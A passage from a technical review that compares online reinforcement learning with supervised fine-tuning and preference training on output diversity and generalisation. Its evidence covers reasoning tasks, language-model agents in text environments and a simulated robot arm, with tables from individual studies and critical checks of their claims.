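Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF's higher win rates came with less varied output. They sampled 16 summaries from each policy for each of 500 prompts. They measured variety in wording by counting distinct sequences of one to five words, and variety in meaning by comparing embeddings of the summaries. On both measures, PPO's summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT's. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that the policy favoured a particular style regardless of the input. A third measure, based on whether summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference.

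Strengthening the KL penalty reduced the variety of summaries for a given post even further, and it also lowered the win rate. The researchers saw no meaningful differences in diversity for instruction following, but they suspected that their measures worked poorly on long answers.

Karouzos and colleagues applied similar measures to Llama's news summaries. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Training data and measure | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
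|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit: wording | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Reddit: meaning | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Artificial news labels: wording | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Artificial news labels: meaning | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The paper's claim that online RL preserves diversity is only partly true. After training on Reddit, PPO had the least variety on both measures, and both online methods used less varied wording than the three offline objectives. Online RL had a clear advantage only with artificial labels, where variety in meaning almost disappeared for SFT and the offline methods. Those methods learned directly from the teacher's answers, whereas PPO and GRPO trained on the model's own answers and used the teacher's preferences only through a reward model.

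In one comparison, a DPO model trained on artificial labels used the same template to summarise articles about food trends, a Greek island and the rules of football. Each summary began with what the article discusses, then covered what the author argues or describes, and finally what the article recommends. Someone reading a single summary might not notice the template, and repeated samples contradicted one another less, which is desirable in factual work. The loss of variety matters more for story writing, or when a developer generates many answers to select the best. For such uses, Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be preferable to RLHF despite its lower win rate.

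## Does online RL transfer better than supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks?

On reasoning tasks, online RL has usually done better in new environments than SFT on a small or uniform set of examples. In several later experiments, SFT matched online RL when researchers used more examples, more varied prompts or fuller explanations. But much of the best SFT data came from models already trained with RL, so these experiments are weaker evidence than they seem about whether online training is necessary.

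Most of this evidence is test scores and gains over the starting model. The generalisation gap is rarely useful here because scores in algebra and on a medical exam are not on the same scale.

### Cards and street directions

The claim that SFT memorises while RL generalises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model sees four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each number once and equals 24. In the navigation task V-IRL, it follows written directions through street scenes from real cities. Both tasks have a text version and an image version.

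One set of tests changed the rules. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 at test. In navigation, the model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use commands such as "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rule, so a policy that used it could succeed. A second set of tests changed only the images. The model trained on black suits and was tested on red ones, or trained on routes in New York and was tested on routes in other cities.

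Every run began with some SFT. One copy of the resulting checkpoint then continued with SFT and another switched to PPO, with equal compute in the rule tests. A verifier checked each attempt and returned a message, and the model could then revise its answer.

| Change at test | Task | Shared start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Rules | Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
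| Rules | Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Rules | Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Images | Cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Images | Navigation | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The card scores are percentages of games solved, and the navigation scores under changed rules are percentages of correct steps. RL had the higher test score in all six comparisons. Under changed rules, most of the difference comes from further SFT lowering scores. RL gained 3 to 11 points, while SFT lost up to 79.5. RL still failed 85% of the text card games under the new rule. Its gains were much larger when only the images changed. However, the navigation scores in the last row equal 3, 2 and 14 out of 18, so that test set was probably very small.

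In the image version of the card game, SFT also did worse than RL under the training rule, and ten more runs with other settings did not fix this. SFT's low test score there therefore partly reflects a failure to learn the task. SFT made the model worse at reading the cards, while RL made it better. Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT neglects the few tokens that name the cards because the reasoning tokens far outnumber them.

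RL also transferred better when the model could revise its answers. With the same compute, it improved the score under the new card rule by 5.99 points when the verifier checked up to ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points when it checked one.

The experiment doesn't show how well RL transfers without SFT, because every run that applied RL directly to the base model failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses, and the verifier could not extract an answer to reward. A little SFT taught the model the required format, but too much was harmful. When RL started from an over-trained checkpoint, it could not restore performance under the new rule, and the model kept applying the old one. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper suggests that RL can work without SFT first, and Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the base model.

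### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested a larger shift by training Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems and evaluating it on other subjects. For SFT, they used correct solutions generated by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One version included the larger model's long "thinking" before the answer, and another left it out. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers.

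| Average score | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT with thinking | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT without thinking | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

These averages are calculated from the individual test scores. The paper reports an average of 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores in that category average 51.0.

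SFT transferred to other reasoning tasks, raising scores by about 15 points, compared with 21 for RL. Nearly all of SFT's gain came from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6. On programming problems, SFT with thinking lowered the score from 29.7 to 21.9, while RL raised it to 40.6.

The difference was largest on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions or answering questions about a passage. Part of this difference may come from the format of the answers. On HaluEval, a test of detecting invented facts in a text, SFT with thinking scored 2.3. Guessing between two options would score about 50, so the model was probably not answering in the format the scorer expected. The low score therefore isn't evidence that the model lost knowledge, though the failure matters to users who need that format.

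The two methods also used very different amounts of data. GRPO sampled 16 rollouts per problem over 140 steps, which comes to more than 1.1 million rollouts if each batch held 512 problems, as the settings suggest. SFT used one solution per problem.

Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 public models using a "transferability index". For a group of tests $g$, let $\Delta R_g$ be the average relative improvement over the base model. The index is

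$$\mathrm{TI}_g=100\times\frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

RL models generally scored higher on the index. But seven of the nine SFT models in the main comparison started from instruction-tuned models, while all five RL models started from base models, so the SFT models had more instruction-following ability to lose. The index also divides by the gain in mathematics, which inflates the scores of models that learn little mathematics. SFT without thinking scored 741.5 on other reasoning and RL scored 79.6, although RL had the better average in both groups. The controlled experiment is the stronger evidence.

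### Changing the prompts and the explanations

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) studied the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They traced SFT's collapse under new rules to its training prompts. If every prompt says a king counts as 10, a model can ignore that sentence and still fit the data perfectly.

To check this explanation, they built a "fake" Sokoban in which the prompt asked for numbered moves but the scorer accepted only the old words, such as "up". After ordinary SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 93% of these puzzles and none of the genuine puzzles with numbered moves. The model could solve the puzzles but disregarded the new instruction. The explanation fits the card game less well, since the same model scored only 1% in the fake version of that game.

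Lin and colleagues then changed the SFT data in two ways. First, they varied the prompts. In Sokoban, they replaced the names of the moves in each example with four random words, which the prompt explained. In the card game, they gave the face cards several values. Second, they replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. The table gives the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B in new environments.

| Training | Sokoban: numbered moves | Sokoban: larger grid, two boxes | Cards: faces worth 5 | Cards: faces worth 11–13 | Five cards |
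|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, answers only | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Varied prompts, answers only | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompts, worked reasoning | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Varied prompts, worked reasoning | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| RL after brief SFT | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Varied prompts fixed the problem of renamed moves. The paper also presents them as a remedy for the failures that Chu and colleagues found, but its results for the card game don't support this. When face cards were worth 11 to 13, the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, varied prompts left success at 0.07. That rule introduces larger numbers as well as a new instruction, and worked reasoning was the only thing that helped the model handle those numbers.

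With both changes, SFT beat RL on every test in the table. SFT's score also fell less on the card rule from Chu and colleagues, from 0.96 to 0.89, while RL's fell from 0.93 to 0.80. Results with Llama-3.1-8B were less clear. RL did better with five cards, at 0.37 against 0.23, but did very badly in Sokoban. However, RL had solved only 43% of the training puzzles, so its Sokoban scores are weak evidence about transfer. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on a set of environments that included the test ones, which probably inflates all of these results.

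### Training for longer

SFT may also look worse than it is because researchers stop training too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 correct mathematics solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, they saw much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues, with a large gain in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. They then trained for eight passes. The programming score fell from 37.5 to 14.8 after 20 updates, then rose to 55.1 by the end. The instruction-following score fell from 64.2 to 36.1, then rose to 68.9.

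The recovery depended on the model and the data. Qwen3-1.7B, trained the same way, ended slightly below its starting score in both programming and graduate-level science. Short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered the 14B model's programming score to 20.4. Worked solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints, raised its programming score to 43.8 and its science score from 44.1 to 53.0. SFT on a narrow task can therefore improve performance broadly if the examples show how to search for an answer and check it.

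Training on the same long reasoning made the model less safe. The 14B model gave harmful help on 20.0% of harmful test requests before training and 53.7% after. Training on the same solutions without the long reasoning raised the figure only to 23.3%.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same questions for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, for example scoring 63.3 against 51.2 in science. However, this RL run reached only 19.7 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while Huan and colleagues' RL run reached 55.7 from the same base model, so SFT probably beat a weak version of RL. Ren and colleagues say the result does not establish a general advantage for SFT, since they matched neither total compute nor the number of generated tokens.

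### Matching RL's rollouts

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked how much of RL's lead over SFT comes from the amount and source of its data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics questions and tested it on twelve other sets of reasoning tasks, including science, medicine, planning, flight booking, physical common sense, and questions in Chinese and Indonesian. GRPO, with eight rollouts per question, raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the twelve other sets.

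For SFT, the researchers collected answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the Qwen2.5-7B model they had just trained with RL. They first used one correct answer per question, about 15,000 examples in total. SFT on these examples matched or nearly matched RL in mathematics, but not on the other tests.

The RL model was trained on eight answers per question, including wrong ones, so Hou and colleagues enlarged the SFT datasets. They first matched the number of correct rollouts from RL (39,623), then added 98,641 incorrect ones to match the RL total of about 138,000.

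| Average on the twelve other tests | One correct answer per question | About 138,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| SFT on answers from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| SFT on the best mixture | 40.1 | 44.4 |
| RL, for comparison | 43.8 | 43.8 |

With one answer per question, the best mixture took 70% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B. With the full budget, the best mixture was 90% and 10%, and it scored 0.6 points higher than RL. SFT on the full budget of the RL-trained model's answers alone matched RL.

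This lead is too small to show that SFT is better, and the evidence supports a tie. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions, so the difference is about one standard error. It also comes from single training runs, and another run could change the order. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture, with half its answers from each source, scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

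Imitating wrong answers helped, perhaps because many of them evidently went wrong only near the end. Hou and colleagues used two models to check the reasoning in samples of the incorrect rollouts. One rated it correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and the other in 82%. When the researchers replaced about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones, the score was 43.4, almost the same as before.

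More computation alone does not explain the improvement. Three passes over the 39,623 correct answers take nearly as many updates as one pass over the full set, but they led to a lower score on the other tests. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, however, eight passes over about 2,500 examples scored 59.9 in science, compared with 46.8 for one pass over 20,480. Their solutions were long and came from a larger model, and one pass may not be enough to learn them. The best balance between repetition and new examples therefore seems to depend on how hard the answers are to imitate.

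The choice of training questions also mattered. SFT on about 10,000 questions that RL had solved at least once did better on the other tests than SFT on the larger set of about 15,000. GRPO filters questions in a similar way automatically, because a question gives no learning signal when all its rollouts earn the same reward. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of vision-language models, attributes part of RL's advantage to its implicit focus on questions of medium difficulty, and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the SFT data.

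Three of the twelve tests account for about four fifths of RL's average gain: ACPBench, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult language tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a broad exam with up to ten options per question). On five of the tests, RL changed the score by no more than one point. On MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 9.2, the RL model scored 45.7, and the model trained with SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per question scored 1.1. The SFT score is far below guessing, which again suggests that the model gave answers in the wrong form. Ren and colleagues measured 34.8 for the Qwen2.5-7B base model on the same exam with a different set-up. Some of RL's apparent improvement in reasoning may therefore come from more often giving answers in a form the scorer can read.

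### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more rollouts to the wider range of solution methods they contain. They used a language model to label the methods in each rollout, such as modular arithmetic, symmetry or proof by contradiction, and found 138 in all. A few methods were very common and most were rare. The number of methods that appeared at least 100 times rose from 101 with one rollout per question from the RL-trained model to 132 with eight. Models trained on more rollouts also used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and answered more questions correctly with them.

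In a more direct test, the researchers trained a model on rollouts that used only the common methods. On MMLU-Pro, it used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers. A model trained on the ordinary mixture used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. So the training data affect which methods a model uses in other subjects. The effect on the total score may be small, because 68 additional correct answers are little more than half a percentage point if the counts cover all of MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions. Rare methods could still account for more of the benefit indirectly, for example by making the model less reliant on a few routines.

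The paper also analyses a very simple model with one attention layer. Each question has $K$ correct methods, and method $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the SFT answers. A training question contains clues to many methods, while a test question contains a clue to only one. After training, the error on a test question that needs method $k$ satisfies

$$\text{RL: } O(K^{-3}) \text{ for every } k,\qquad \text{SFT: } \begin{cases} O(K^{-3}) & \text{if } p_k\ge 1/\log K,\\ \ge 1/2 & \text{if } p_k\le 1/K.\end{cases}$$

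RL does well on all methods because it rewards every correct method equally and, in this model, learns to use them equally. SFT copies the uneven mix of methods in its training data, so it learns the rare ones only weakly.

The theorem fits the experiments loosely. The methods' shares of the data must add up to one, so at most $\log K$ methods can reach the threshold at which SFT is sure to succeed, or six out of 1,000. The result also does not include the size of the dataset. Collecting eight times as many answers from the same source gives more examples of a rare method but does not change its expected share. The theorem therefore explains why uneven data could harm SFT better than it explains why more data helped.

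### Where the best answers came from

In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, SFT matched RL only when at least half of its training answers came from a model trained with online RL. For Qwen2.5-7B, SFT on the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B alone recovered only 2.9 points of RL's 10-point gain. They match the number of rollouts that each method trains on, but don't count the compute needed to produce the SFT data. A developer who followed their best recipe would first run RL, then sample a large set of answers from the trained model, and then run SFT.

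The experiment does show that a model can gain the benefit of online RL from a fixed dataset. The second copy of Qwen2.5-7B learned only by imitating the RL-trained copy's answers, without trial and error, and did as well as that copy in other subjects. But this doesn't show that online RL was unnecessary, because online RL produced the answers in the dataset.

Much of the other evidence for SFT also depends on data from models trained with RL. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on each task. Ren and colleagues obtained similar results with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which had also learned to reason through RL. The clearest exception is Lin and colleagues' answer-only Sokoban data, which came from a search algorithm. With varied prompts, these data raised success with numbered moves from zero to 0.89, compared with 0.69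 for RL, but they did not help with harder puzzles.

A more decisive experiment would sample about 138,000 rollouts from Qwen2.5-7B before any RL and use them for SFT. If the resulting model matched the RL model on the twelve tests, the number and variety of answers would be enough to explain RL's lead. If it fell short, the fact that answers improve during online training would have to explain part of the lead.

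## How well do language-model agents and robot policies carry over to new environments?

Language-model agents trained with online RL improve greatly on new tasks in the environment where they trained, but much less in other environments. In one simulated robot benchmark, PPO beat imitation learning under every kind of change tested, most clearly when the arm or the object was in an unfamiliar position. Most of these experiments compare online RL with an untrained model or with SFT, so they provide little evidence about offline preference training.

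As in Procgen, and unlike in mathematics, one unusual action can lead an agent or robot to a situation missing from the training data.

### From easy tasks to hard ones, and from one environment to another

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five text environments. The environments were WebShop, a store; BabyAI, a grid world; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items; and ALFWorld, where it does household chores. Each score is an average over eight attempts per task.

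The researchers first varied only the difficulty of the tasks, which they judged by how often the 7B model solved them before training. After training on easy WebShop tasks alone, the model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks themselves raised it to 81.4, so training on easy tasks produced nearly all of that improvement. In SearchQA, training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1, compared with 27.0 after training on hard questions.

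Transfer to other environments was much weaker. Training on WebShop raised the 3B model's WebShop score by 72.56 points but its average score in the other four environments by only 6.29. Across all five choices of training environment, the 3B model gained an average of about 51 points in the training environment and 3.32 elsewhere, while the 7B model gained about 41 and 3.44. The table gives the untrained 7B model's scores and the change in points after training in each environment, with the training environment in bold.

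| | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Change after WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| Change after SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| Change after TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| Change after ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
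| Change after BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The largest gain in a new environment came from training on SearchQA and testing on WebShop, both of which involve searching. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search bar and got irrelevant products, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right item. ALFWorld and SearchQA were hard to transfer to. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so a model new to it gets no hint about what to try instead.

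The researchers attribute the 7B model's large drop in WebShop score after BabyAI training to the list of available actions that BabyAI shows at every step. A policy may learn to depend on this list and then fail in environments without one. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

Agents also failed differently outside their training environment. GPT-5-mini classified the failed rollouts and found that, in WebShop, 4.3% of failures by agents trained in WebShop involved forgetting or contradicting earlier steps, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere.

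### Training in more than one environment

The researchers also trained the 7B model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The second stage usually lowered the score in the first environment only slightly, with an average drop of about two points. For example, a model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.32 on WebShop, down from 86.50. The largest drop was 9.25 points, in TextCraft after further training on SearchQA.

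The paper also says that the two-stage model performs as well as or better in the second environment than a model trained there alone. In its detailed results, however, the two-stage model scored lower in 15 of the 20 pairs, and 2.3 points lower on average across all 20. For example, a model trained on ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.59 on BabyAI, compared with 88.79 for one trained on BabyAI alone.

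Models trained in two environments in sequence scored on average about 3.8 points higher than the untrained model in the three environments they had not seen, hardly more than the 3.44-point gain after training in one environment. The gains differed greatly depending on the order of training. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.63, while the reverse order gave 25.00, below the untrained model's score.

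Finally, the researchers trained models in all five environments, either one after another or on a random mixture of tasks, and both methods gave similar results. This is useful to a developer who wants one agent for several known environments, but it does not test transfer to new ones because no environment was held out of training.

Every comparison in this work is between GRPO and the untrained model, or between versions of GRPO. The results show how far online RL carries over, but not whether it carries over better than offline training, because nobody trained an SFT or DPO agent on the same tasks.

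### When training lowers scores elsewhere

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* found losses, whereas the Qwen experiments found small gains. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory SciWorld. The untrained model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so they prepared two starting models. They trained one with 20 steps of RL on WebShop, and the other with SFT on expert SciWorld demonstrations and the model's own ALFWorld and WebShop rollouts.

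In 16 of the 18 cases the paper reports, further RL in one environment lowered the score in another. For example, training the first starting model on WebShop reduced its ALFWorld score from 25.8 to 10.8. Some of these losses reflect forgetting more than failed transfer. Sokoban training cut that model's WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0, undoing some of what the model had just learned from RL on WebShop. The Qwen models had no such preparation and came from a different family, so the two papers do not directly contradict each other.

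The SFT stage limited losses in the environments it covered. After the same Sokoban training, the second starting model's WebShop score fell only from 38.3 to 34.0. But SFT made the model more prone to losses in Sokoban, which it left out. Training on WebShop barely changed the first model's Sokoban score (12.5 to 12.8) but lowered the second model's from 14.1 to 9.0. An offline stage can therefore improve or worsen how well later online RL transfers.

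Performance in other environments also depended on the training environment. Training on Sokoban or SciWorld harmed it least and training on ALFWorld harmed it most, although ALFWorld looks more like a realistic task than Sokoban does. The researchers suggest that environments help when they give the agent a lot of text to process and require long plans. With only four environments, many other differences could explain the ranking, so they tested the effect of more text directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw in half of the rollouts. When the first starting model was trained on ALFWorld, this raised its WebShop score from 15.2 to 23.8, recovering part of the loss there, but lowered its Sokoban score from 14.0 to 11.2.

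### New rooms and new chores in ALFWorld

ALFWorld has a standard test split, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. *Learning How to Remember* (2026) describes the benchmark as having six types of chore in 120 scenes, such as kitchens and bedrooms. The "seen" test set contains 140 tasks in rooms that occur in training. The "unseen" set contains 134 tasks with the same chores and commands, but in new rooms with different layouts.

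New rooms are a milder test for an agent than new kinds of task. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained with GRPO and rewarded only for finishing the task, scored 76.6% in seen rooms and 71.1% in unseen ones. It scored only 29.7% when trained on four types of chore and tested on the other two. Also rewarding intermediate progress raised the score in unseen rooms to 85.4%, but the score on new chores only to 30.5%. A high score on the standard split of unseen rooms is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a new kind of task.

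Some online methods do better than others on new chores. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained agents on four types of chore and tested them on two others. Ordinary RL reached 58.1% on tasks that involve cooling an object and 36.0% on tasks with two objects. Meta-RL, which aims to teach the agent how to explore an unfamiliar task, reached 81.0% and 50.2%.

Online algorithms can differ widely in how well they perform in new rooms. *AgentWorld* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with PPO, GRPO and two other online algorithms, and all four improved it substantially on both splits. But in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), a modified GRPO that changes how credit for success is divided among an agent's actions beat ordinary GRPO by 23.7 points in seen rooms and 29.2 in unseen ones. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn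 RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares its agent with one trained by GiGPO, another relative of GRPO that gives credit step by step. The paper's agent led by about 12 points in unseen scenes, roughly double its lead in seen ones. The result of comparing "online RL" with an offline method therefore depends heavily on which online algorithm is used.

*SEEA-R1* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing preference training with online RL. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, in ALFWorld. From each situation, a tree search tried up to five actions, followed them further and estimated the reward each would lead to. The researchers then used these data for SFT, DPO or GRPO, keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same. The best success rates in unseen rooms were 16.79% for SFT, 25.37% for DPO and 32.46% for GRPO.

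GRPO's seven-point lead over DPO amounts to nine or ten of the 134 tasks, only a little more than one standard error. Reporting each method's best result during training also tends to inflate the scores. More importantly, the DPO run was semi-online rather than offline, because the latest policy collected new rollouts in every iteration. All three methods trained on fresh data of this kind. The experiment therefore suggests that GRPO used fresh data better than DPO did, but it doesn't show how DPO would have performed with a fixed dataset.

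The same paper lists Qwen2.5-VL with the label "SFT + DPO" and a success rate of 11%. The label probably describes how the model's developer trained the published version, before any practice in ALFWorld, so the low score is weak evidence against offline preference training.

### Research agents trained offline

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for training agents fully offline. They trained an agent for "deep research", which means answering difficult questions through many rounds of web search and reading. They generated 66,000 questions by having a language model explore links between obscure people, places and things on the web. Proprietary models then answered such questions with search tools, and filtering out errors and weak reasoning left about 33,000 rollouts for SFT.

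For DPO, the SFT model answered each question several times, and a stronger language model scored the answers. Pairing each of the two best answers with each of the two worst gave up to four preference pairs per question and about 21,000 in total. The answers were therefore on-policy when DPO began, but no new ones were sampled afterwards.

The table gives scores on six benchmarks and includes two systems that used online RL. All the benchmarks contain questions from outside the training set, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) also requires reasoning that differs from ordinary web search.

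| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B, SFT | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker-8B, SFT and DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B, online RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, SFT | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | – | – |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, online RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | – | – |

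DPO improved on SFT in all six tests, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. OffSeeker beat WebExplorer, an online system of the same size, on three tests and lost on the other three. This supports the paper's claim that a small research agent can be competitive without online RL.

OffSeeker does not show that online RL would add nothing. In the two WebSailor rows, which compare a model before and after online RL, the BrowseComp-ZH score rises by 15.8 points, while DPO raised OffSeeker's score by 2.4. WebSailor is a larger model trained on different data, so these gains are not a fair comparison of the two methods. In another 9-billion-parameter system, DeepDive, online RL slightly lowered the BrowseComp-ZH score, from 15.7 to 15.1. A fair test would apply DPO and GRPO separately to OffSeeker's SFT model, using the same questions.

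Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model that had first received SFT, but mainly to measure its cost. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees and took 20 to 30 minutes each. They put the search fees for OffSeeker at zero, which leaves out the searches needed to collect the data. The generated questions took 11.2 tool calls on average. At the paper's price of $1 per thousand searches, 33,000 rollouts of that length would cost about $370 if every call were a search, not counting the rejected rollouts and the attempts for DPO. The offline approach still has an advantage because other developers can reuse the dataset, whereas every new GRPO run incurs its own search fees.

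Comparisons between such systems also depend on how researchers run the test. Expanding OffSeeker's context window from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens raised its GAIA score from 33.98 to 56.31, a far larger change than DPO produced.

### A robot arm with new objects, new tables and new positions

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared PPO with imitation under many separate changes. They used OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate. Training used 16 objects and 16 table appearances, and varied the positions of the object and plate.

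The SFT demonstrations came from a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. The researchers tried up to 64,000 demonstrations, but success levelled off at about 16,000, so they used the policy trained on 16,000 as their baseline. PPO started from a model trained on only 140 demonstrations. It received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it.

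The tests fall into three groups. The vision tests used new tables or laid distracting textures over the image. The semantics tests used new objects, plates or wordings, or put several objects on the table. The execution tests changed the starting position of the objects or the arm, or moved the object during the attempt. The table gives average success rates for each group, calculated from the individual tests.

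| | SFT | PPO | PPO's lead in points | Relative drop, SFT | Relative drop, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | 16 | | |
| Vision (5 tests) | 64.2% | 76.6% | 12 | 18% | 18% |
| Semantics (7 tests) | 54.0% | 72.8% | 19 | 31% | 22% |
| Execution (3 tests) | 39.8% | 78.3% | 39 | 49% | 17% |

PPO had the higher success rate in all five vision tests. Liu and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable on vision, which is true of the relative drop in success rate. PPO's average lead in these tests was slightly smaller than its lead under training conditions, so better learning of the task can account for all of it. Most of its lead in the semantics tests was also already present in training. PPO's lead grew substantially only in the execution tests, by about 23 points.

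The paper also reports that PPO did 42.6% better than SFT on unseen objects and tables. This is evidently a relative figure, since PPO led by 26 points on unseen objects and 12.5 points on unseen tables in separate tests.

The PPO policy's more varied training may explain the execution results. It moved through a wider part of the workspace and turned its gripper to more angles, while the demonstrations clustered around the planner's paths. PPO also practised recovering from its own failed grasps. When the object moved partway through an attempt, the SFT policy typically carried on towards the wrong place and succeeded only 28.6% of the time, compared with 74.5% for PPO. The demonstrations probably never showed an object moving during an attempt. Demonstrations that included recoveries might narrow the gap, but the experiment did not test this.

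The abstract also ranks PPO above DPO and GRPO for this kind of model, based on a separate comparison of how well each method learned the pick-and-place task, with two training runs per method. The full results for the vision, semantics and execution tests in the appendix cover only SFT and PPO, so the paper has no evidence that DPO transfers worse to new objects or positions.

The preference data may also have limited what DPO could learn. Liu and colleagues inferred preferences between whole rollouts from the same sparse reward that PPO used, although the robot version of DPO they adopted was designed for richer scores. Two failed rollouts often earn the same reward, even if one came much closer to success. They suggest this as one reason for DPO's weak learning, along with the difference between its fixed dataset and the situations the policy meets when it acts.

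### Combining demonstrations with online RL

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, used the same benchmark to test whether demonstrations could make PPO more efficient while keeping its advantage in new environments. They first trained a better SFT policy, which averaged 62% across the changed environments after 7,500 training steps on 2,000 demonstrations. The earlier policy averaged about 55% after 60,000 steps on 16,000 demonstrations. Some of PPO's original lead therefore came from a weak SFT baseline.

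They then added the offline data to PPO in two ways. One adds the behavioural cloning loss on the demonstrations to the PPO loss. The other penalises the policy for moving away from the frozen SFT policy, and minimises

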